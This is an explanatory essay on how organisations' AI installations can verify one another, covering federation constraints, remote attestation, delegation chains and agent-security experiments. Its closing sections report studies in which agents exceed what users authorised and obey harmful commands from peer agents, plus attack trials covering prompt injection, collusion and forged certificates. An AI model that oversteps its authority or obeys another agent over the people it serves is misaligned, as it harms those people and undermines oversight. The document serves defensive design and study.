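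Naming constraints deal with the weakness that DigiNotar exposed. National can restrict Region to names under a domain such as ".north.example". A statement by Region about "hospital-c.north.example" would then pass, but one about a hospital in the south would fail, even if Region's genuine key had signed it. Because the constraint begins with a dot, it covers everything below "north.example" but not "north.example" itself. National can also exclude names, and an exclusion overrides a permission.

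If browser makers had accepted DigiNotar's certificates only for names ending in ".nl", the false Google certificate would have failed, but a false certificate for a Dutch ministry would still have passed. Naming constraints limit the names for which A relies on an issuer, but A depends on that issuer as much as before for the names that remain.

In X.509, a certificate policy is an identifier for the rules the authority followed when it issued the certificate, such as checking a passport in person. A policy constraint can require every later certificate in the chain to come under an acceptable policy, but A still has to trust that the issuers followed the rules.

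OpenID Federation's metadata policy applies to the settings that members declare about themselves, such as their signature algorithms. Issuers lower in the chain can tighten a policy but can't loosen it. In an example from Hedberg and colleagues, the trust anchor accepts two methods for services to authenticate themselves, and the issuer below it accepts only one of these. The combined policy is the overlap, so services can use only that method. If the lower issuer had listed only a third method, the overlap would have been empty and the chain invalid.

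A federation of AI installations might want to use this kind of policy for more than login settings. National could define a setting for the hash of the model's weights and require an approved value. But the policy would apply to what C declares, which may differ from what C runs. If National used the "one_of" operator, A's software would compare C's declared hash with a list of approved ones, and C could pass by copying a hash from the list. The "value" operator would be worse, because it replaces whatever C declared with the required value. A would then see the approved hash among C's settings even if C had honestly declared a different one.

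A federation may define new kinds of constraint, but software that doesn't recognise a constraint has to ignore it. If National created a constraint that admitted only installations with a recent safety test, hospitals with older software would still accept installations that lacked such a test. Additional policy operators are safer in this respect because an issuer can mark them as critical, and software that doesn't understand a critical operator must reject the chain.

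Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. Every statement in a chain must be unexpired, so the chain lasts only until the first one expires. If Region's statement about C is valid for a day and National's statement about Region is valid for a year, A needs a new statement about C from Region every day.

If somebody steals C's key, waiting for the certificate to expire may be too slow. In X.509, the issuer can add the certificate to a signed revocation list, which relying parties have to fetch. If A can't reach the list, refusing the request might delay treatment, but accepting it would let a thief keep using the stolen key by blocking A's access to the list. In OpenID Federation, Region can stop publishing its statement about C or publish one with a new key. A hospital that fetches fresh statements will notice the change straight away, but one that relies on stored copies may accept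 the stolen key until those copies expire. Members can also publish their old keys with a reason for revocation, such as "compromised", so that A can find out which key was valid at the time when it checks old records after an accident.

All these limits apply to a chain, not to the member at its end. If C has a second chain that doesn't pass through Region, Region's limits don't apply to it. A has to check each chain separately, and if several are valid, it may have to choose one, possibly the one with the laxest rules.

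### Exchanging keys directly

Hospitals can avoid a common authority by exchanging keys in pairs. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, works this way when organisations federate. Each organisation runs its own *trust domain*, in which it issues identities to its programs, and publishes a bundle of the public keys that verify them. If organisation A's operator decides to accept organisation B's domain, the operator configures A's systems to fetch B's bundle regularly. A's systems use these keys only for names in B's domain, so they would reject an identity in organisation C's domain that B's issuer had signed.

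B's arrangement with C therefore gives A no reason to accept anything from C, and A always knows which issuers it has accepted. But each pair of hospitals needs its own arrangement, so three hospitals need three and 30 need 435, and somebody has to check each time that the first bundle really came from the other hospital. This seems manageable for a small group of hospitals that exchange sensitive records, but not for a national network in which any hospital may need to contact any other at short notice.

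*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes names for AI agents that include the organisation vouching for them and stay the same when an agent moves to another server. A relying party can accept organisations one by one or keep a list of trust anchors, as a browser does. It can also use *cross-certification*, in which one organisation vouches for another's key and the relying party accepts the second organisation for specific purposes. Rodriguez leaves the choice to each deployment.

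That choice affects one of the scheme's main security claims. Rodriguez argues that a thief who steals one organisation's signing key gains no authority over another organisation's agents. This holds if A has accepted each organisation directly, but it seems doubtful under cross-certification. If A accepts C's key because B has vouched for it, a thief with B's key could vouch for a false key in C's name. To notice the substitution, A would need a further check, such as comparing the key with the one on C's own website.

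### Trust marks and the missing inspection

OpenID Federation provides *trust marks* for federations that want to state more about their members than names and keys. A trust mark is a signed statement that a member meets certain requirements, and the member includes it in its configuration. The trust anchor can publish a list of the issuers it accepts for each type of mark. If it leaves the list for a type empty, anyone may issue that mark. A federation may also let members sign their own marks.

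To check a mark on C's configuration, A first establishes a chain to the issuer. It then confirms that the mark applies to C and is within its validity dates, and that the issuer's signature is genuine. If someone else owns the mark, A also checks that the owner has authorised the issuer. Hedberg and colleagues compare this to vehicle inspection, where a government sets the requirements and private companies inspect the cars and issue the marks. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes the most important step, that someone has done the inspection, as a mechanic does when checking a car's brakes. A's checks don't establish this and would succeed even if nobody had examined C's system.

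The value of a mark issued without an inspection depends on how the issuer could know that the claim is true. National can certify that C has signed the federation's agreement on incident reports, because it has the signed agreement in its files. That is useful to A and doesn't require anyone to examine C's assistant. But National can't tell from its files whether the assistant gives safe advice about drugs. If it certifies this because C filled in a questionnaire, A learns that C made the claim and that National was willing to endorse it. Endorsing the claim might make National more careful, especially if it could be liable, but it adds no new evidence about the assistant. When an issuer does inspect, A needs to know whether the inspector is competent, which accreditation is meant to establish.

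The facts behind a mark can also change after it is issued. An expiry date is optional, and a mark without one never expires, so Hedberg and colleagues recommend that its issuer offer some way to check whether it is still valid. But this check reflects a change only if the issuer learns of it. If C gives its assistant write access to patient records, National will keep giving the same answer about the mark until somebody tells it about the new access.

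Rodriguez describes a similar mechanism for agents, in which an organisation signs a token that lists what its agent can do, such as approving invoices. Because the organisation is vouching for its own agent, the token gives A someone to hold responsible but no independent opinion of the agent. Rodriguez accepts that the token doesn't prove the agent is "online or behaviorally competent".

### What Italy's federation did with these tools

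Italy runs the first national system based on OpenID Federation. Citizens use it to log in to public services with their electronic identity cards. It has nothing to do with AI, but it shows how organisations use these limits in a federation with thousands of members. Hilbig, Kupris and Schreck, in *All You Need is Trust*, scanned its public statements every day from May 2024 to July 2025, though their tools produced broken output on 48 of the 456 days. The federation grew from 1,584 members to 12,789 in that time, mostly because the education ministry brought in more than 7,000 services in March 2025. The number of intermediate issuers rose from 6 to 21, but the federation had one trust anchor throughout.

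The issuers rarely used constraints. In the last scan, about 11% of the 12,524 subordinate statements had a constraints field, but nearly all of these fields were empty. Only 22 statements set a constraint, and in each one the trust anchor limited an intermediate issuer to admitting login services. The anchor also set a maximum path length of 1, which no chain exceeded. No issuer used naming constraints, which is surprising because they would have limited the damage from a stolen issuer key. They would also have been easy to adopt, since almost all the services already had names under their issuer's domain.

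Metadata policies were more common, appearing in 39% of subordinate statements. Most of the rules came from the trust anchor, and the intermediate issuers largely repeated them. In 79 statements, the issuer misspelled the name of the policy field or put the rules in the wrong place, so software should ignore those rules. Hilbig and colleagues checked these cases by hand and found no harm, because the anchor's own policy still applied. A federation in which regional issuers set their own rules would lack this protection. Some Italian services also had two chains, one through an intermediate issuer and one directly to the trust anchor. A relying party that chose the direct chain would have bypassed any rules the intermediate issuer had set.

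Nearly every member had a trust mark, as the Italian rules require, and 99.66% of the marks were of the same type, for a public login service. A relying party could learn hardly anything from them that it couldn't learn from the chain itself. About 9% of the marks had expired. The one member registered specifically as an issuer of trust marks had issued none, and the address for checking whether a mark was still valid returned an error.

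The federation's compliance depends on which version of the standard it is measured against. Under draft 24, which Italy had based its system on, 12.28% of the statements were invalid and another 16.36% produced warnings. Most of the errors involved trust marks and came from members under a single intermediate issuer, so correcting one organisation's software would have removed most of them. Under the final version 1.0, almost no member met every requirement. Hilbig and colleagues reasonably attribute this to changes in the standard, not to bad work by the Italians. They regard the system as mature and found no sign that anyone had exploited its weaknesses. Their scans covered only what members published, so they could not show whether each service enforced the rules when a citizen logged in.

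Many statements were valid for far too long. About 61% of the members' configurations had a lifetime of 20 years, and one statement was valid for more than 1,900 years. Most members produced a new statement whenever someone asked for one, so they could easily have used shorter lifetimes. A thief with an old key and an old statement could have kept using both for years with any relying party that didn't ask for a fresh copy. The trust anchor also had no public list of its old keys, so past statements would be hard to verify after a key change.

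The most serious weakness was that members shared keys. Every subordinate statement and configuration in the last scan had a valid signature, but one intermediate issuer and all 7,599 services under it used the same key, probably because they shared a host. Another key appeared 1,760 times. Anyone who obtained the first key could have posed as the issuer or any of its services. If Region ran its hospitals this way, A could verify a valid chain to C's name and still be unable to tell from the signature whether a request came from C or from another hospital in the region.

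## What remote attestation proves about the software running

A certificate chain doesn't show hospital A what software C is running, but *remote attestation* can provide evidence of it. C's machine signs a report on its own software, and someone elsewhere compares the report with reference values. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, sets out the general scheme. It gives the example of a healthcare system that might refuse to send health records to a system that isn't known to be in a good state. It qualifies this with "for some value of 'good'", because whoever writes the policy decides what counts as good.

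### Five roles and a chain of measurements

Suppose C runs its assistant on a server whose hardware holds a signing key that ordinary software can't read. Five of the roles that Birkholz and colleagues define matter here:

- The *attester* is C's server, which produces signed *evidence* about itself.
- The *endorser* is usually the hardware maker. It vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine device that measures software properly.
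- The *reference value provider* supplies the approved hashes. For the weights, this could be the model's developer.
- The *verifier* checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values, and issues an *attestation result*.
- The *relying party* is hospital A, which uses the result to decide whether to send the medication list.

One organisation can fill several roles. If A is its own verifier and chooses its own reference values, it doesn't need B.

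A program could report anything about itself, so another part of the machine has to measure it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a small program in read-only memory starts first. It hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), records the hash and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can in turn measure an application such as C's assistant. A tampered bootloader may record a false hash for what it loads, but it can't change its own hash, which was recorded before it started. The verifier can detect that the bootloader's hash is wrong and disregard everything recorded after it. Nothing measures the first program, so the verifier has to trust the hardware maker's assurance about it.

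Servers use different kinds of hardware for remote attestation. Some have a separate security chip that stores and signs the hashes other components send it. Others run the assistant in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the rest of the machine should not be able to read or alter. Cloud providers call this approach *confidential computing*.

### One exchange, from challenge to decision

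If A does its own checking, C's request for the medication list could lead to the following exchange:

1. A generates a *nonce*, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to C's server.
2. The protected part of the server collects the recorded hashes, adds the nonce and the public key of the current connection, and signs all of this.
3. The server sends A the signed evidence, together with the hardware maker's certificate for the signing key.
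4. A checks the certificate with the maker's key, which it holds as a trust anchor, and then checks the signature on the evidence.
5. A confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. A compares each hash with its reference values.
7. A applies its own rules to the result and sends the list or refuses.

A may refuse in step 7 even if every hash matches, for example because nobody has given C permission to read this patient's record. A also has to act when verification fails. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security hardware, points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs its results where nobody looks.

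Without the nonce, C could save a report from a day when it ran approved software and send it again after switching to something else. With the nonce, A knows that the server signed the report after A chose the number. But the hashes in the report can be much older than the signature. Birkholz and colleagues therefore suggest adding two intervals and comparing the sum with a limit:

(time of check − time A sent the nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < limit

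Suppose A rejects measurements more than 24 hours old. A sends the nonce at noon and finishes its check four seconds later, but the server measured the weights when it last started, nine days ago. The measurement is now nine days and four seconds old, so the evidence fails even though the signature is new. A measures the four seconds on its own clock. The nine-day figure comes from C's server, so A can use it only if it trusts the protected part of the server to report times correctly.

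The server can sign the current time instead of a nonce, but then it needs a clock that its operator can't change. Alternatively, a distributor can send all hospitals the same new identifier at regular intervals, and each report can include the latest one. A then doesn't have to track a separate nonce for every peer, but an attacker who delays the identifiers could make A accept old evidence as fresh.

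The evidence includes the connection's public key because a genuine report could otherwise come from the wrong machine. IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) explains that secure channels such as TLS, which protects most web traffic, primarily establish who the peer is. Without the key, C could talk to A from a machine running unapproved software and have a second, approved machine answer the challenge. Including the key ties the report to the connection, provided the matching secret key never leaves the approved machine.

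### Passports and background checks

Many hospitals would rather have someone else do steps 4 to 6. The details of evidence often differ between hardware makers, and a draft summarised in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to be able to appraise that evidence. A separate verifier can appraise it for them in two ways.

In the *passport model*, C sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to A, as a traveller shows a passport. In the *background-check model*, C sends its evidence to A, which forwards it to the verifier, as an employer might check a job applicant's claims with a former employer.

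| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacts the verifier | C, before it deals with A | A, when C makes a request |
| What C sends to A | A signed result | Evidence, which A forwards without interpreting it |
| Age of the result | Possibly hours or days | Can be new for each request |
| If the verifier is offline | C can use its existing result until it expires | A can't get a new result |
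| Who receives details of C's software | The verifier, and A if the result includes them | The verifier, and possibly A |

A passport saves work because C can show one result to 30 hospitals. But if C changes its system prompt an hour after the check, those hospitals may rely on the old result all day. That may be acceptable for questions about free beds, but a background check seems more suitable for questions about a patient's medicines. The two models can also be combined if A returns the verifier's result to C, which can then use it as a passport elsewhere.

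In both models, A needs only the verifier's key to check the result, but A relies on the verifier's judgement of C's evidence instead of judging that evidence itself.

### What an attestation token contains

The hospitals also need a common format for these messages. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines one that works for both evidence and results. A token is a signed set of *claims*, each with a name and a value. The paper's simplest example has a nonce, a serial number, a number identifying the manufacturer, and the name and version of the software, "Acme IoT OS" 3.1.4.

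The name and version are weak evidence, since somebody can alter a program and keep its name. Lundblade and colleagues define separate claims for *manifests*, in which the software's maker describes what it supplied, and *measurements*, which the device itself produces, such as by hashing its files. A needs the measurements, because a manifest can't show that C left the software unchanged. A token can also include the machine's uptime and whether any debugging facility is switched on, since such facilities may let somebody inspect or change a running program.

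The verifier can report each comparison with a reference value as a success, a failure, not run, or absent. A's software shouldn't treat "not run" or "absent" as a pass, because the result might contain no failures if C's server never measured its guardrails.

By default, software that receives a token ignores any claims it doesn't understand. If the hospitals added a claim for the hash of the system prompt, older installations would ignore it. The hospitals could prevent this with a *profile*, a document that narrows the format for a particular use and can make claims compulsory. The Open Compute Project, which develops open designs for data-centre hardware, has published one that prescribes the signing algorithm, among other things.

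The format doesn't set a minimum level of security. A token from a tamper-resistant chip and one from an ordinary program can contain the same claims. A verifier may also pass on some claims without checking them. If a result names C's model, A has to find out whether the verifier compared a hash or copied the name from C's evidence. Lundblade and colleagues leave each relying party to learn the rules of each verifier it uses.

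### What a complete report on an AI installation would cover

A full configuration attestation for hospital C would have to cover at least seven parts. These include *sampling settings*, which control how the model chooses among likely next words and how random that choice is, and *guardrails*, which are filters that block or change certain inputs and outputs.

| Part | What the server could measure | Main difficulty | In Sun and Evans's list for language models |
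|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the file | The file is large | Yes |
| Inference software (runs the model) | Hash of the program and its libraries | Frequent updates | Libraries and execution environment |
| System prompt | Hash of the text | A has to read the text before approving it | Not named |
| Tools | Hash of the tool list and permissions | A tool may run on somebody else's machine | Not named |
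| Sampling settings | Hash of the settings file | A single request may override them | Not named |
| Guardrails | Hash of the filters and their thresholds | A filter may be a second model with its own weights | Not named |
| Memory | Hash of the store at one moment | The contents change with use | Not named |

*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) lists four things to attest for a large language model: the execution environment, the security state of the hardware, the weights and the software libraries. It also mentions that runtime configurations change often, and a broad definition of the execution environment could include the prompt. But a system that attested only these four things could give hospitals A and C matching software reports despite their very different prompts.

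Cloud customers seem to get similar assurance. The Trusted Computing Group describes a few signals an operator could give them to show that the machine comes from a trusted vendor, has the expected serial number, and runs the intended software version. Whether this covers the prompt depends on how the operator builds the software. If C stores the prompt, tool list, sampling settings and guardrails in the same file as the inference program, one hash covers them all. If the program fetches them from a database after it starts, that hash stays the same whatever the database contains.

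Language models usually run on accelerators such as graphics processors, so a report on the main processor alone would miss the chip that does most of the calculation. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators can exchange encrypted data directly with a protected virtual machine, without giving the host's operating system access to it. A verifier would want evidence from both the main processor and the accelerator.

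Some of C's parts are difficult to measure usefully. A hash of the web-search tool's description fixes how C's assistant calls the tool, but not what a search will return tomorrow. No one can approve in advance what the assistant's memory will contain next week, either. C could instead give its assistant an empty memory for every request from A, and the server could measure the software that enforces this rule, so that A would be approving a fixed program.

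A also has to know what an approved hash stands for. If the model's weights are public, A can download the file and compute the hash itself. For a proprietary model, it would have to rely on the developer for the hash. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when something real backs it, such as an audit. An operator can also publish its software and record each version in a log that it can't later rewrite. The log makes it hard to install a malicious version secretly, but it doesn't show that anyone has inspected the code.

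### When A needs to trust B

If A sends C a nonce and checks the evidence against its own reference values, its conclusion doesn't depend on B or on C's operator describing the software truthfully. A still relies on the hardware maker, its own choice of reference values, and the measurements covering the parts that matter.

If B checks C and tells A that C passed, A depends on B's competence and honesty. B may have compared only the weights, approved a prompt that A would reject, or not checked at all. A therefore needs referral trust in B, as it would for any other recommendation.

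B can also forward C's signed evidence without giving an opinion on it. A can then check the hardware's signature and the hashes itself, and B can't alter the hashes without invalidating the signature. However, A can't tell how recent the evidence is, because C's server answered B's nonce and A doesn't know when B chose it. The token format allows several nonces in one token. If C's server includes a nonce from A and another from B, each hospital can confirm that the token was created after it chose its nonce.

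A more ambitious option is to attest the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues describe a relying party "A" that first checks a verifier "B" as if B were an ordinary attester. If B's evidence satisfies A, A may accept B as a verifier of others. Suppose B runs its checks in a program on protected hardware, and A has approved the program's hash. If the hash covers only the program, B could still load a lax policy or the wrong reference values. If it covers those as well, A knows exactly which checks B's machine makes, and B's result is little different from one A could have computed itself. A then depends much less on the judgement of B's staff, but still depends on the hardware in B's building.

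Attestation comes closest to making trust transitive when the verifier is attested, because this removes most of the need to trust B. Attesting B's clinical assistant would not do this, since the assistant's hashes contain no information about how B checks other hospitals.

C may still prefer to show its evidence only to B rather than to every hospital that asks, because the evidence can reveal that a server runs firmware with a known weakness, which would help an attacker. A also has to update its reference values whenever a peer changes an approved part. If each of 30 peers changes its prompt once a month, A has a new prompt to read every day, on average. These problems probably explain much of the appeal of shared verifiers. When A should accept another organisation's check is a separate question.

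### Joining reports on separate parts

C's main processor and its accelerator may each sign their own report. If C sent the two reports side by side, an attacker could replace a bad one with a good report from another machine. Lundblade and colleagues prevent this by placing one signed report inside the other, so that the outer signature also covers the inner report. The inner report inherits no claims from the outer one, so it must include its own. For example, even if debugging is off for the server as a whole, the accelerator's report must include that claim for the accelerator.

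Sun and Evans want a single proof for many parts that C can update without measuring everything again. Their main construction is a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. Suppose that h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of C's weights, prompt, tool list and inference software, that H is the hash procedure, and that ‖ means joining two strings:

- left = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)
- right = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
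- root = H(left ‖ right)

C's server signs only the root. To show A that the approved weights are among the parts, C sends the hashes h₂ and "right", and A recomputes the root using its own value for h₁, the hash of the approved weights. For 1,000 parts, C would need to send only about ten hashes. If C changes its prompt, the server recomputes h₂, "left" and the root without rereading the huge weights file.

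Sun and Evans also want the proof to be the same whatever the order of the parts, and one way they achieve this is to sort the hashes before pairing them. In an AI installation, sorting could hide a swap between two texts. Suppose C has one text that serves as its system prompt and another that tells a tool how to summarise records. If somebody swaps them, the hashes are the same, so the sorted tree has the same root even though the assistant now follows the wrong instructions. C's server can make the swap detectable by hashing each text together with a label for its role.

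One property that Sun and Evans require, called "transitivity", is that if the proof for an enlarged system verifies, the proof for the original system verifies too. So if a check of C's whole installation succeeds, a check of its weights and prompt would also succeed. This property is unrelated to trust between organisations, so it gives A no reason to accept B's word about C.

The paper offers definitions and constructions but no experiment, so it provides little evidence of how the method would perform in a running service. With any construction of this kind, each part may also be on A's approved list even though nobody has tested the parts together.

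### Sharing attestations in a federation

A large federation would need a great many agreements if every pair of hospitals had to arrange its own exchange of reference values and results. In *Distributed Remote Attestation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a shared publication channel, such as a distributed ledger, a record that many parties keep jointly and that is hard to alter unnoticed. Hardware makers publish their keys there, software suppliers publish reference values, and verifiers publish results. Hospital A can then look up a result about hospital C and decide whether to use it.

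A can take either reference values or results from the ledger, but they require trust in different parties. If A checks C's evidence against the model developer's published hash, it trusts the developer's statement about its own file, whereas if it uses B's published result, it trusts B's examination of C. The ledger can show who published an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a result is correct. Wang and colleagues recommend that published results include the time of the check and a period of validity, so that A can at least judge their age.

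*Federated Infrastructure Layer for Cross-Platform Device and Application Attestation* (Lu, May 2026) focuses more on differences between manufacturers. In its design, each manufacturer, cloud provider or company can keep its own trust domain, and verifiers accept evidence from several domains. A *claim normaliser* translates each maker's terms into common ones. For example, Android and Apple devices use different mechanisms to check the software they start with, but both would produce the common claim "oemboot". A could then write one rule for all devices.

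The translation can hide important differences. One hospital's system might check that it runs an approved model by hashing the weights, while another's reads the model's name from a settings file. If a normaliser turned both results into "approved model", A would treat strong and weak evidence alike. Lu lists ambiguity in this translation among the security risks. The design attaches a confidence level to claims, but Lu's example gives a level of 3 without defining the scale. Lu also does not settle how domains come to trust one another, but mentions cross-signing, public logs and shared registries as possibilities.

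Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that the IETF has not adopted as standards and that expire after at most six months. The draft by Wang and colleagues was due to expire in July 2026, and its security considerations section contained only the word "TODO". Lu's draft expires in November 2026 and covers security considerations in one sentence. Both are useful sketches of what a federation would need, but a hospital couldn't build a secure system from either alone.

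### What a valid report leaves open

Even when A checks C's evidence itself, A has to trust the maker of C's hardware. If A, B and C all use servers with the same maker's processors, that maker is a trust anchor for the whole federation. Someone who obtained the maker's endorsement key could certify fake devices, and every hospital's checks would accept them. Having both A and B verify C wouldn't help, because both checks would rely on the same key. Evidence from a second maker's hardware would help if C's server had it. Attestation also gives less assurance when a cloud operator makes its own chips, because the company that vouches for the machine also runs it.

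A can rely less on the maker by storing the keys of particular servers instead of accepting every device the maker has certified. It still needs the maker, or its own analysis of the device, to establish that each key is safe. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so an organisation may trust a machine on its own premises but not the same model elsewhere. In a federation, the peer's machine is nearly always off-site. Researchers have continued to publish attacks on trusted hardware since 2025, so a valid report is strong evidence of C's configuration but not proof.

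A report also describes a single moment. C can change its prompt a second after signing, and no freshness limit can rule this out. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) defines a streaming form of attestation alongside the usual challenge and response. Streaming would shorten the gaps between reports, but it would add little if each report repeated hashes taken when the server last started.

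Finally, an approved configuration can behave badly. Lu points out that a system can pass attestation even if its software was compromised before installation, because the hash then matches the compromised version. An assistant can also be unsafe without any tampering. Measuring a configuration doesn't produce test results, although someone could bind test results to the measured configuration. If A has approved C's prompt, which tells the assistant to answer at once, C's evidence will match every reference value even when the assistant recommends penicillin to a patient without asking about allergies.

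## Requests that cross from one organisation's agent to another's

Certificates and attestation don't show whether anyone entitled to do so has given C's installation permission to read a patient's medication list. People can pass on part of their permissions. For example, a doctor can let her hospital's assistant read some of the records she can read, and the assistant can pass some of that access on to another hospital's installation. Unlike trust, authority can pass along a chain like this, provided that each link can only narrow it.

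### A grant that shrinks at every step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three signed files, or tokens, for the first link, from a person to an agent. One identifies the user and another the agent. The third, the *delegation token*, is the user's signed statement that this agent may act for her. It refers to the other two, for example by their hashes. It should also give the permission's limits, its expiry time and an address where others can check whether she has withdrawn it.

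NostrAgent, whose trust score a single misjudged peer could inflate, handles delegation separately and by stricter rules, which allow for several links. Suppose a doctor at A wants to know whether a new drug is safe for her patient. A's assistant can't check interactions, so it asks B's assistant, which has a drug-interaction database. B's assistant then asks C's, which has web search, to look for recent warnings about the patient's medicines. Each of them passes on part of its access to the patient's record at A:

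| Grant | From | To | May read | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor at A | A's assistant | Medicines, allergies, test results | 18:00 |
| 2 | A's assistant | B's assistant | Medicines, allergies | 14:00 |
| 3 | B's assistant | C's assistant | Medicines | 13:00 |

At 12:15, C's assistant asks A's record server for the medicines and presents all three grants. The server is ordinary software with no language model in it. Under the rules of Larsen and Moghaddam, it works back from the last grant to the first and checks that:

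- each grant covers only capabilities, resources and actions that the one before it covered
- no grant expires later than the one before it
- the chain is no longer than the maximum, which the doctor has set at three
- whoever signed each grant had received the one before it
- the chain doesn't loop back on itself.

Everything is in order, so the server releases the medicines. If C's assistant asked for the allergies too, the server would refuse, because the third grant doesn't include them. B couldn't have given C the test results either, since B never had access to them.

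Suppose A learns at 12:30 that someone has broken into B's server. A marks the second grant as revoked and republishes it, and every chain that depends on that grant then fails, including C's. A doesn't have to contact C or even know that B involved it. In tests on a local network, Larsen and Moghaddam found that a revocation reached all three of their message servers in about a third of a second. But those servers don't synchronise with one another, so a hospital that consults only an outdated one could still accept the old grant.

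The chain works because being part of something is transitive. If C's rights are part of B's, and B's are part of those of A's assistant, then C's are part of the assistant's too. A's server can check this without assessing C. But A does rely on B's choice of C, and once C has the medicines, the grants don't control what it does with them. The doctor could rule this out by setting the maximum chain length at two, so that B couldn't pass anything on.

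### Gaps that narrowing leaves

NostrAgent's rules have their own gap, because they treat an empty list of resources or actions as "no restriction". Suppose the doctor limits her grant to one patient, but A's assistant leaves the list of patients empty in its grant to B. B can then name a different patient in its grant to C. The server compares each grant only with the one before it, so it accepts all of them, and C can read a record the doctor never made available. Larsen and Moghaddam disclose this problem and advise operators who need such limits to set them in every grant. The server could also compare each grant with all the earlier ones.

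Narrowing doesn't control totals either. In an example from *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), several customer-service agents each pay a customer compensation within their own limits, but together they exceed the company's cap. Delegation can have the same result. If A lets B read up to 50 records, and B passes that limit on to both C and a fourth hospital, no link widens the permission, but the two hospitals can read 100 records between them. To prevent this, A's server would have to keep a running count of all records read under the original grant.

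An agent may also get data through another agent that has more access. Suppose B can read A's test results under a separate agreement, and C's assistant asks B's assistant for them. If B's assistant fetches them with its own permissions, A's server receives a valid request from B with no sign that C is involved. Ma and colleagues describe one repair, in which the request carries the original requester's permissions so that A's server can refuse what C isn't allowed to see.

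A can enforce all these limits because the records are on its own server. It has less control when its assistant asks B's assistant to work on B's data and describes the limits in ordinary language. South and colleagues suggest that B's assistant should translate the description into exact permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and return them for approval. Both sides then have a record of what they agreed, but A depends on B to enforce the permissions.

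Few organisations could build such a chain from standard parts. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard that lets every server along a chain from A to B to C trace the authority back to the person who gave it. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found no built-in limits on delegated authority in three widely used agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They also found that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, ties each access token to one server but doesn't narrow authority from one agent to the next.

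Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that issues a narrower token at each step. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised agent that had received a delegated task could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one token. The result illustrates the principle but is a weak test, because the shared token was valid for everything by design. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose.

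### Instructions from other agents

The checks described so far run outside the model, and recent measurements suggest that they should. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents went beyond what their users had authorised in 17.6% of cases with malicious instructions and in 23.5% of cases with only benign pressures. Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped less often, in 14.0% of cases compared with 21.6%, but this association does not show that consulting the user caused the difference.

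Models also seem to defer to other agents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model in its tests carried out a harmful command when a peer agent requested it. Newer models may be more careful, but *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) still finds that agents in a lower-status role are more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

Better judgement in the model might not be enough. As *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) points out, a message can look harmless even though its sender has no authority to make the claim in it. For example, a lecturer's agent might be allowed to announce a new deadline, while a student's agent isn't. Both could send the same message, so the receiving agent can't tell from the wording whether to act on it.

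### An experiment that adds one check at a time

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how much outside checks help. They simulated a federation of eight organisations, each with five agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They ran the attacks on only two of the eight, and most of the attacks took place inside one. Their design has four checks that can block a request or an action:

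1. **Identity:** the agent must sign the request with its own key.
2. **Certificates:** the agent's organisation must vouch for that key. The organisations exchange the keys of their certificate authorities directly, and each authority may vouch only for its own agents.
3. **Configuration:** the agent's model, its web-search tool and the hash of its system prompt must match approved values.
4. **Permissions:** fixed rules apply whenever an agent reads from or writes to a database.

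A fifth component keeps a signed log and blocks nothing. Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attack cases and ran each in five wordings on five models, three times per combination, which makes 75 trials per case. Five judge models then voted on whether each attack had failed. The table gives the percentage of trials in which it did, for seven of the cases and for all 14 together:

| Attack | No checks | + identity | + certificates | + configuration | + permissions |
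|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Another organisation orders a change to records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Repeat of a completed transaction | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Collusion | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
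| All 14 cases | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Each check stops the attacks that Nguyen and Husain designed it for and has little effect on the rest. Some of the other figures change by 10 to 25 points from one column to the next with no mechanism to explain it, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise.

Without the checks, the outcome depended heavily on the model. The attacks in the top row failed in 20% of trials only because a model happened to refuse. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024, so current models might give quite different figures in the first column. Changing the model would matter much less where a check refuses a request before any model sees it.

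The success rate of prompt injection remained at about 52% throughout, because the malicious instructions arrive in data that a properly identified agent is allowed to read. These attacks always succeeded on two models but failed in 93% of trials on another. In the collusion case, a request that combines private data from two offices looks exactly like a legitimate task that needs both, so a rule against it would also block honest work. The log flags such requests, including the legitimate ones, for someone to review.

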